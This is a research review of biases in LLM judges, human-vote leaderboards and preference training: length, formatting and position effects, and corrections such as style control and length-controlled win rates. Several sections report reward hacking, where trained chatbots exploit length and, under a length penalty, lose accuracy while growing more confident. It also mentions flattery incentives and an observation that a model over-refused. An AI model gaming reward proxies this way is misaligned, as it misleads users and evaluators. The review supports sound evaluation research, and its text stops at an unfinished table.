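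Its weak point is the assumption that each judge has one constant bias. Zarei and colleagues reversed the direction of the bias by moving the article. In the résumé and colour experiments, Yin and colleagues found that models favoured the first of two strong options and the second of two weak ones. A single *b* estimated across these opposing biases could be near zero and correct nothing. A tester would have to estimate *b* separately for each prompt and, ideally, each level of quality.

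Removing the order effect also doesn't make a judge agree with people. Cai and colleagues use a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the scores in a second step. Zhang and colleagues' model combines human labels with order-swapped verdicts from GPT-4o-mini. Adding the judge's verdicts raised the model's accuracy in predicting expert raters' labels for summaries from 43.7% to 65.3%, but lowered its accuracy for crowdworkers' labels from 68.9% to 42.3%. The two groups had different standards, and the verdicts moved the estimates towards those of the experts. Whether that is an improvement depends on whose preferences the test is meant to represent.

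A second model can also audit the judge. Soumik describes a detector that checks a judge's verdict and reasoning for signs of bias, but did not include it in the comparison. Such a detector may share the judge's preferences, so it needs the same tests with swapped and padded answers. Swapping the order of the answers is a simple audit that doesn't require a second model. If the verdict changes, a person should check that comparison. Researchers have also tried to predict these changes from a judge's internal activations, which would avoid running the judge twice.

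## Length in human votes and leaderboards

People who compare chatbot answers tend to choose the longer one. On Scale AI's Showdown leaderboard, users of a chat service vote between two models' replies. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Users could also call a tie, so the two figures don't add up to 100%.

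These data are observational, because no experimenter decided how long each answer would be. Researchers who padded answers to test model judges knew the extra words added no facts, but in a record of votes, the longer answer may also be more accurate or complete. However, such records can contain over a hundred thousand votes from people asking their own questions.

### Adding length to the Bradley-Terry model

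Most leaderboards of this kind use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning wins and losses into ratings. It gives each competitor a strength *s* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Two equally strong models each win half of their contests, and a model that is stronger by 1 wins about 73%. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. To correct for length, it adds a term to the formula:

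P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γd)

Here *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, usually in standard deviations, and γ is a coefficient that the program estimates together with the strengths. Bold text, lists and other features can each have a term of their own. (The correction for order in the previous section worked the same way.)

Suppose A and B are equally strong, γ is 0.17 and A's answer is one standard deviation longer. A's chance of winning is then σ(0.17) ≈ 0.54 instead of 0.5. On the usual rating scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds, this advantage equals about 30 points. The corrected leaderboard ranks models by *s* alone, which estimates how they would compare if their answers had the same length.

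The program estimates γ by comparing contests with different gaps in length. If A wins 500 of 1,000 contests against B when their answers are equally long, and 542 of 1,000 when A's are one standard deviation longer, the program counts the 42 extra wins as an effect of length, whether or not the longer answers also contained something useful.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used this kind of regression to correct a model judge. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the score is the model's win rate. Both the judge and the baseline were versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The score was easy to manipulate through the prompt. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%,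 while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

Their formula for the log-odds of a win has three parts:

log-odds = difference in strength + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + effect of the instruction's difficulty

The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. This narrowed the range of the baseline model's win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while several open models with long answers fell eight places.

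The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered only 38 models, and the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena did not yet correct for length, so correcting the judge's results brought them closer to uncorrected human votes. That suggests the judge favoured length more than the voters did, or that developers had tuned their models to score well with the judge.

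### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. In 2024 the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high there, and Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, which ran the site, introduced "style control" partly to explain these rankings. The method added four terms to the Bradley-Terry model: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text.

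Each term uses the difference between the two answers divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. After standardisation, the coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 because it then included some of the effect of length. The table shows how the rankings changed.

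| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Controlling for formatting alone moved some models further on the leaderboard than controlling for length alone, even though length had by far the largest coefficient. A feature with a modest coefficient can still have a large effect on a model's position if the model uses it in nearly every answer.

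Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, applied the same four control terms to a GPT-4 Turbo judge on Arena-Hard. Without the control, asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With it, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary version 41.7. The control makes the benchmark harder to game, but these scores don't show whether it also removed credit for useful detail.

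Analysts also have to choose which features count as style. A later analysis by Arena, as the site is now called, added emoji and emotional tone to the list of style features. After this change, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

### Votes in the French arena Compar:IA

The most detailed analysis of this kind uses votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner, covering 116 models in the main analysis. They measured each answer as it stood at the time of the vote, leaving out later turns of the conversation. Besides length and formatting, they measured readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. Their main measure of variety is the share of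 distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on the answer's length.

The table gives the percentage change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. The first column comes from a model with only the five formatting features, and the second from a model with all 13 features.

| Feature | Formatting only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0 | +11.0 |
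| Headers | +9.1 | +6.8 |
| Lists | +6.6 | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Emoji | +3.5 | +3.3 |
| Code blocks | +0.8 (not significant) | +2.4 |
| Length | not included | +8.3 |
| Vocabulary variety | not included | +16.8 |

These advantages are small in any one contest. An 8.3% increase in the odds turns an even contest into 52 to 48, and even vocabulary variety only makes it 54 to 46. The figures are not directly comparable with Chatbot Arena's, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the difference between the two answers' values instead of dividing it by their sum.

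The estimates for bold text and vocabulary variety were the most robust to changes in the analysis. When the researchers kept only contests between randomly paired models, the estimates were +12.4% for bold text and +16.0% for vocabulary variety, while the estimate for length fell to +5.0%. The estimate for bold text was much lower in conversations with several turns (+3.1%) than in those with one (+15.8%). People choose whether to continue a conversation, so this difference doesn't show that reading more made them care less about formatting. Vocabulary variety may partly reflect technical or specific language, so it isn't clearly a matter of style.

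Length affected the odds of winning much more among short answers than among long ones. Being one standard deviation longer raised the odds by 44.6% among answers of below-median length, but by only 6.3% among longer answers.

Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. For example, gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Yet the full set of features predicted only 64.2% of the votes correctly, compared with 63.5% for formatting alone. When many models have similar ratings, a small correction can shift rankings this much.

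### RSI Arena

In a smaller set of votes, the style terms had a different order of importance. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten AI agents each trained the same base model into a chatbot. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the chatbots with one another and with NVIDIA's own version. The agents used the votes to train their models further, and a second round of voting followed. The researchers used the same four style terms as Chatbot Arena. The table gives the coefficients, with 95% intervals for the two rounds.

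| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

In the first round, list items and bold text had larger coefficients than length. But that round had only 795 usable votes, the intervals overlapped heavily, and the one for length included zero. In the second round, with 1,096 votes, length had the largest coefficient and the one for bold text was negligible. The first result is therefore weak evidence that formatting matters more than length.

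The longer answer won 72% of the first round's decisive votes. That percentage also includes the effects of formatting and of differences between the models, which helps explain why it seems high for a coefficient of 0.169. The lowest-rated model, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave answers of under 150 characters 21% of the time. Style control raised its rating by 91 points but left it in last place, so the measured style differences did not fully explain its losses. At the top of the leaderboard, NVIDIA's version led the best agent-trained model by 21 points before style control and was level with it afterwards.

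Coefficients can also differ between tasks. When Arena (then called LMArena) added new models to its search leaderboard in August 2025, it stopped applying style control there by default. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it did so because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat.

### Is a preference for length a bias?

Longer answers often contain more useful information, and the voters usually wrote the questions themselves, so they can judge to some extent how much detail they wanted. The Compar:IA results are consistent with this, since extra length helped most when answers were short and more likely to have left something out. If completeness is part of quality, correcting for length penalises models for giving complete answers.

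Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked through contests between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted that GPT-4o-mini used lists and line breaks heavily, while Claude refused too many requests. Because refusals are usually short, controlling for length can compensate Claude for some of the votes it lost by not answering, as if it had lost them by being brief.

Dubois and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme version of this error. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. A safeguard that limits the size of the length term reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, more than three times the ordinary rate.

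There is also evidence that voters respond to length and presentation for poor reasons. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short. An answer can be too short to be useful, but preferring false information to missing information is generally hard to defend.

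Careful annotators may be less influenced by length. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from internet forums and tested how well their scores predicted other sets of preferences. Adding terms for length and formatting made a substantial difference for Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4 labels, but hardly any for labels from trained annotators who followed specific guidelines. If length mattered only as a sign of completeness, one might expect the annotators to reward it too. The comparison is imperfect because the groups judged different answers to different questions.

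Benchmarks with known answers offer a possible check on the rankings, but so far they don't favour the corrected ones. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the Compar:IA rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of benchmark performance. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking and 0.64 after the full adjustment, a difference that was not statistically significant. A benchmark that only checks final answers also can't show whether a longer explanation was clearer. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that removing style leaves a purer measure of ability.

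Both considerations probably matter, and the right ranking depends on its use. The raw ranking is better for finding out which chatbot people prefer, while the corrected one is harder for a developer to climb by making answers longer. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both side by side.

### Separating length from quality

More votes would make the coefficients more precise but wouldn't settle how to interpret them. A regression can adjust only for measured features, and nobody has measured how complete or correct each of the 137,000 answers was. Including an overall strength for each model doesn't solve this, because the same model answers some questions better than others. The effects of length and formatting are also hard to separate, as the shrinking coefficients for lists and bold text show.

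The effect of waiting time can be hard to separate from the effect of length, because long answers generally take longer to write. On Showdown, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may read a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that some unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) used a better design for this kind of question. It compared votes on the same stored answers when they were fresh and when the site replayed them, and the replayed answers did much worse.

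The same approach would work for formatting. A site could randomly show an answer with or without its bold text and headers, leaving the words unchanged. Length is harder to test because the words added to an answer may be useful. An experiment would need at least two longer versions of each answer, one with padding and one with the same amount of relevant new information. People would vote between each longer version and the original, without knowing which was which.

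Suppose the padded versions won 52% of their contests and the informative ones 60%. The preference for length alone would then add ln(0.52/0.48) ≈ 0.08 to the log-odds of winning for that increase in length, and the rest of the informative versions' advantage would reflect the new information. A leaderboard could subtract the 0.08 and leave the value of the information in the ratings. A length coefficient estimated from ordinary votes combines the two effects, so subtracting it would also remove some of the value of the information.

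## Training experiments on answer length

Developers use preferences like these to train chatbots as well as to rank them. In RLHF, a slight preference for length in the data can grow as it passes to the reward model and then to the chatbot. In a training experiment, researchers can change one stage and measure the effect on the finished model, which they can't do with a record of votes.

### From preference data to longer answers

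In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked answer length through every stage of training, using Llama-7B and three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange and uses upvotes to determine which answer is better. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers and was told to make one worse. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, then trained a chatbot against that reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

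| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain explained by length (%) | 98 | 47 | 73 |

To calculate the last row, they grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each range. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored barely higher after training than before, so almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers.

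The 98% is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a version with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 85%. Stack's share may be lower partly because its answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow. Some of the added length may also have been useful.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content entirely:

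reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

Simulated annotators (OpenAI models that stood in for people) judged the resulting chatbots better than their starting versions in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The figures for ordinary RLHF were 58%, 58% and 63%. The simulated annotators may have favoured longer answers, but that can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but these won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the chatbot had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, answers on those two datasets got longer still and won only 53% and 51% of comparisons.

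The reward models' behaviour during training helps to explain how a weak 56% preference for longer answers could produce a correlation of 0.72. The models had low confidence on most pairs. Where their confidence was high, the longer answer was usually the preferred one, and their high-confidence mistakes also favoured the longer answer. Length was an easy pattern to learn from noisy data, so it influenced the scores more than a 56% preference would suggest.

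The data was also balanced so that, at each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. The results were very different on the three sets. On Stack, the chatbot's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and the annotators preferred them to those of ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward often made training fail. RLHF therefore does not have to make answers longer, but none of the remedies worked on all three sets.

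### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats the change in an answer's probability as the reward:

r = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

where β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Training raises r for preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

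In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied answer length by training the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. In their dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as either.

On the original preference data, r had little or no correlation with length. On answers the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in r. A check on the training data would therefore have missed most of the problem. (These percentages describe differences between answers, so they aren't comparable with Singhal and colleagues' shares of the reward gain.)

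Their remedy adds a length term to the predicted preference, much like the corrections applied to leaderboards:

P(preferred answer wins) = σ(r_preferred − r_rejected + α × difference in length)

If α = 0.01 and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term adds 0.5. At the start of training, when both values of r are zero, the formula then gives the preferred answer a 62% chance of winning, so the model learns less from the pair. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the chance is 38% and the model learns more.

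The correction made answers much shorter. Park and colleagues report win rates up to 20% higher than ordinary DPO's at the same answer length, but those comparisons use different values of β. At the same β, they say the changes are not statistically significant. In one summarization setting, however, the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. With 256 answers in each condition, that drop is roughly 2.5 standard errors, so the correction may have removed something useful.

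*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's mathematics is sensitive to length, independently of any preference in the data. The paper's modified version of DPO shortened outputs by 10% to 40% and improved performance, especially in reasoning.

### Dividing the penalty by length in GRPO

Training can also lengthen answers when the reward has no length bias. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training thinking models, has a model write several answers to the same question. It then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length in tokens.

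Suppose training divides a penalty of 1 evenly among the tokens of a wrong answer. Each token receives a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer, but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly, and wrong answers can get longer over time. Among correct answers, training favors short ones because they receive more reward per token. So when answers grow longer during training, the model's reasoning has not necessarily improved.

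Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) identified this problem in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of by each answer's own length. If the constant is 1,000, every token in both wrong answers receives a penalty of 0.001. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing scores by their spread within the group, which had given some questions more weight than others. In experiments with Qwen2.5 models, it limited the growth in length of wrong answers without reducing accuracy. It doesn't help when the reward itself favours length, because the bias is then in the scores and not in how GRPO distributes them.

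### Removing a length direction from a reward model

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) corrected existing reward models instead of retraining them, because retraining is expensive. They had Llama-3.1-8B write a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded each correct solution to about 477 words.

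A reward model turns each solution into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the score from that. The researchers averaged the representations of the verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for the concise ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p* that separates long solutions from short ones. For any new answer with representation *h*, they removed the part that lies along *p*:

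corrected h = h − (p · h) p

If the score rises along *p*, this removes a bonus for length. If it falls along *p*, the same operation removes a penalty.

The test measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution above the incorrect one. A model without a length bias should be equally accurate whether the correct solution is concise or verbose. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

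| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, couldn't tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. When the correct solution was longer, it chose correctly 83.7% of the time, but only because it favoured long answers, and the correction removed that advantage. The four newer models favoured short answers, probably because their developers had overcorrected for a preference for long ones. The correction closed most of the resulting gap in accuracy for three of them but made no significant difference to Skywork-Llama-8B. Some of the original gap may be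 reasonable, since padding can make a solution worse and a small model may introduce mistakes when it rewrites one.

The correction lowered average accuracy only slightly on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the direction of a length bias can vary with the task. On RewardBench2, AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores rose with length even before the correction, and a correction built on mathematics problems increased the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44.

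Fein and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model. On GSM8K, the correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four reward models changed by at most 0.2 points. For AlpacaEval, they estimated the direction from new examples. After adjustment for length, the corrected choices beat the original ones for four of the five reward models. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose corrected choices won only 46.2% of the time. The study did not train a chatbot with the corrected rewards.

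### A length penalty with side effects

Shorter answers after a correction don't show that the chatbot has improved. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe a failure in which removing one bias from a reward leads training to exploit another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using Skywork-Llama-8B from the table above as the reward model and subtracting a length penalty:

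reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

With λ = 8, an answer loses 8 points for an extra 100 tokens. The researchers trained the model with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. They then tested it on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words. For each TriviaQA answer, the model also gave the probability that the answer was right.

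| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one (%) | 71 | 72 | 71 | 65 |

The penalty changed answer length as intended, and MMLU results showed no harm. But TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower with λ = 8 than with λ = 0, and the model was slightly more confident. RLHF without the penalty barely changed TriviaQA accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence, rather than RLHF in general.

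Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training pressure moved from length to confidence. A plausible reason is that hedging adds words and reward models give it lower scores, so a chatbot that drops its hedges can use fewer tokens and get a higher reward. Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered this reward model's accuracy by an average of 27 points.

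The experiment doesn't establish this mechanism, though. It didn't measure whether more confident answers earned higher rewards during training. Confidence rose by only 4 points, so most of the new gap between confidence and accuracy came from the fall in accuracy. A penalty strong enough to disrupt the model's factual recall could have caused much of that fall without any change in confidence.

The result also comes from one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Answers could be at most 256 tokens long, and a single model judge graded all the TriviaQA answers. The effect was clear only at λ = 8, where the 95% interval for accuracy ran from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the fall could have been due to chance. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do this kind of damage, but not that it usually does or that larger models would react the same way.

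Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjustment for the model and the post. A reward for brevity could therefore encourage flattery. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it.

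### Why a fixed test can miss the problem

Researchers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training uses it to score different answers, which the chatbot itself writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a test on the fixed set can give the same result whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere.

A simplified version of their argument uses only two features, length and confidence, each with variance 1 in the starting model's answers. Suppose the original reward is length plus confidence, and the correction removes length from it. If the features are normally distributed and the drift penalty has strength 1, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward.

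In model A's answers, length and confidence are unrelated. Training raises confidence by 1 with either reward, so removing length from the reward has no side effect. In model B's answers, length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, meaning that shorter answers tend to be more confident. The original reward raises confidence by only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because rewarding length also favors less confident answers. The corrected reward doesn't favor length, so confidence rises by 1.

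A fixed set of answers written by other models would give the same test results in both cases, because nothing in it depends on whether A or B will be trained. In the full proof, Lamparth and colleagues keep the test set, both rewards and the true quality of every answer the same, and change only the starting model. They get four different outcomes:

| | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
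|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Adding more answers to the fixed set or rating their quality perfectly does not solve the problem. Tests that only rank answers also don't measure the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, but a chatbot trained on the doubled rewards drifts further from its starting point, as it would if the drift penalty were halved.

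The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Fixed tests are still somewhat informative. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the accuracy of ten reward models on an earlier version of RewardBench predicted the results of optimising against those models fairly well. The correlation was 0.75 when picking the best of several answers and 0.61 with PPO.

They also found a practical example in a published correction that estimates how scores rise with length across all answers and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, however, the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Picking the best of 64 answers only compares answers to the same question, so the overall reduction was mostly irrelevant to that choice.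 On GSM8K, the correction lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy in picking answers from 71.5% to 67.9%.

### The survey and the proposed evaluation

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies for biases in preference training and found that no study had reported enough to establish a successful correction. With five remedies, true quality appeared to fall in at least one setting. These include Singhal and colleagues' balanced data, Park and colleagues' length term and the removal of a length direction, which three of the same researchers had developed. Another 12 improved the quality of the trained or selected answers, but the studies did not report changes in a full set of other biases. Studies of the remaining 13 did not isolate the effect on quality.

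Many of the 12 may well be successful despite the missing evidence, and most of the papers appeared before anyone had proposed this standard. But the GRPO experiment gives a reason to ask for more evidence, because the λ = 8 models would have looked successful in a report limited to answer length and MMLU.

In the proposed evaluation, researchers would use the corrected reward to train a chatbot briefly, or to pick the best of several answers, and compare the results with those from the original reward. They would report changes in quality, judged independently of the reward model, and in at least length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They would also report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores, and repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families. If quality fell, they would try weaker versions of the correction.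 An improvement at half strength would suggest that the full correction went too far, while no improvement at any strength would suggest that the correction removed useful information.

A second theorem states that measurements of the trained models' answers are enough to tell the four outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since changes in quality and in other biases define the outcomes. It is harder to measure true quality on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. The evaluation also covers only the biases that researchers think to measure, so training could still exploit one they missed.

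## Mathematical theories of position bias

Experiments on trained models can measure position bias but can't easily show whether it comes from the training data or the transformer's design. Theorists have tried to separate the two by working out how information would flow through an untrained network. Their results suggest that the design favours the earliest tokens and the last one. It is less clear how much of the bias in trained models this explains.

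### Why the first token gains influence

A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates every token's representation with a weighted average of the tokens it can attend to. Under a causal mask, these are the token itself and the tokens before it. Suppose a text has three tokens and each gives equal weight to every token it can attend to, as in an untrained network. Token 1 then attends only to itself, token 2 gives half its weight to token 1 and half to itself, and token 3 gives a third to each of the three tokens.

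The model predicts the next word from the last token, so what matters is how much of each token ends up there. After one layer, token 3 is an equal mixture of all three. In the second layer it averages the three again, but token 2 is now half token 1, and token 3 is already a third token 1. The total influence of token 1 is therefore

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18

The same calculation gives 5/18 for token 2 and 2/18 for token 3. Every average used equal weights, yet the first token has more than five times the influence of the last.

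Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain the bias toward early tokens by treating the attention mask as a graph, with an arrow from one token to another if the second can attend to the first. In two layers, information from token 1 can reach token 3 by three routes (via token 1, 2 or 3), information from token 2 by two, and information from token 3 by only one. As layers are added, the number of routes grows fastest for early tokens.

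They prove that in a network made only of attention layers with a causal mask, the first token's share of the influence on every token approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text says. For any later token *j*,

influence of token j ≤ C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where *t* is the number of layers after the first, and C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the learned matrices that set the attention weights stay below a fixed size. It also assumes that the matrices that determine what content attention passes on don't make the representations grow without limit. Under these conditions, the scores behind the attention weights can't be infinitely far apart, so every permitted token receives at least some minimum weight ε. Token 1 can draw only on itself, so influence that reaches it never leaves. Each layer moves at least a fraction ε of the remaining influence there.

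This establishes the direction of the drift but gives little information about its size in a real model. The last token's weights add up to 1, so with 10,000 tokens ε can be at most 1/10,000. After 100 layers, the first token is guaranteed only about 1% of the influence. Its actual share may be much larger, depending on the weights.

Limiting each token's attention to a short window of earlier tokens slows the concentration of influence on the first token but doesn't stop it, because information from the first token still reaches the end through the tokens in between. If all tokens can attend to a fixed group of opening tokens, that group shares the influence.

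### Positional encodings and the missing recency

Most transformers also have a positional encoding, which gives attention information about where tokens stand. One kind, the decay mask, subtracts an amount *m* from a token's attention score for each place of distance. In a single layer this favours nearby tokens. Over several layers it competes with the growing number of routes from distant ones. Wu and colleagues show that, up to constant factors, the influence of a token *x* places back is

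(t + x)! / (t! x!) × e^(−mx)

The first factor counts the routes and the second is the decay. Their product is largest at about x = t / (eᵐ − 1). With m = 0.223, the value in their experiments, the peak in a 24-layer network would be about 92 tokens back. In a long text, this would produce a hump some way before the end, unlike the U-shaped curve that Liu and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Most current models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates each vector by an angle that depends on its position before attention compares the vectors. Under simplifying assumptions, RoPE produces a weaker decay and a similar trade-off. Adding layers again shifts influence towards the beginning.

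Wu and colleagues tested this on small networks that had to find the matching item among eight item-label pairs and give its label. During training, the matching pair was equally likely to appear in any position. The table shows accuracy when the matching pair came first minus accuracy when it came last, in percentage points.

| Positional encoding | 2 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 10.6 |
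| Decay mask | −7.3 | 1.4 |
| RoPE | −0.2 | 4.4 |

Adding layers shifted the bias of all three networks towards the first position, as the theory implies. But the attention-only account must be incomplete, because real models often favour recent text as well, as GPT-3 did when it copied the label of the last example. A model whose output depended almost entirely on its first token would also be useless, yet models with 80 layers respond to the question at the end of a prompt.

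### Residual connections

The missing part is the residual connection, a path that carries each token's representation past a layer and adds it to that layer's output. Return to the three tokens, and suppose that half of the signal in each layer comes through attention and half through the residual path. Over two layers, a quarter of the signal bypasses attention both times, half goes through attention once, and a quarter goes through it twice. The influences on the last token become

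token 1: 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 11/18 = 23/72

token 2: 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 5/18 = 17/72

token 3: 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/18 = 32/72

The middle token now has the least influence, so the curve of influence by position is U-shaped. This shape depends on the number of layers and on how much of the signal goes through attention. The next table extends the calculation, with influence in percent.

| Layers | Share through attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
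|---|---|---|---|---|
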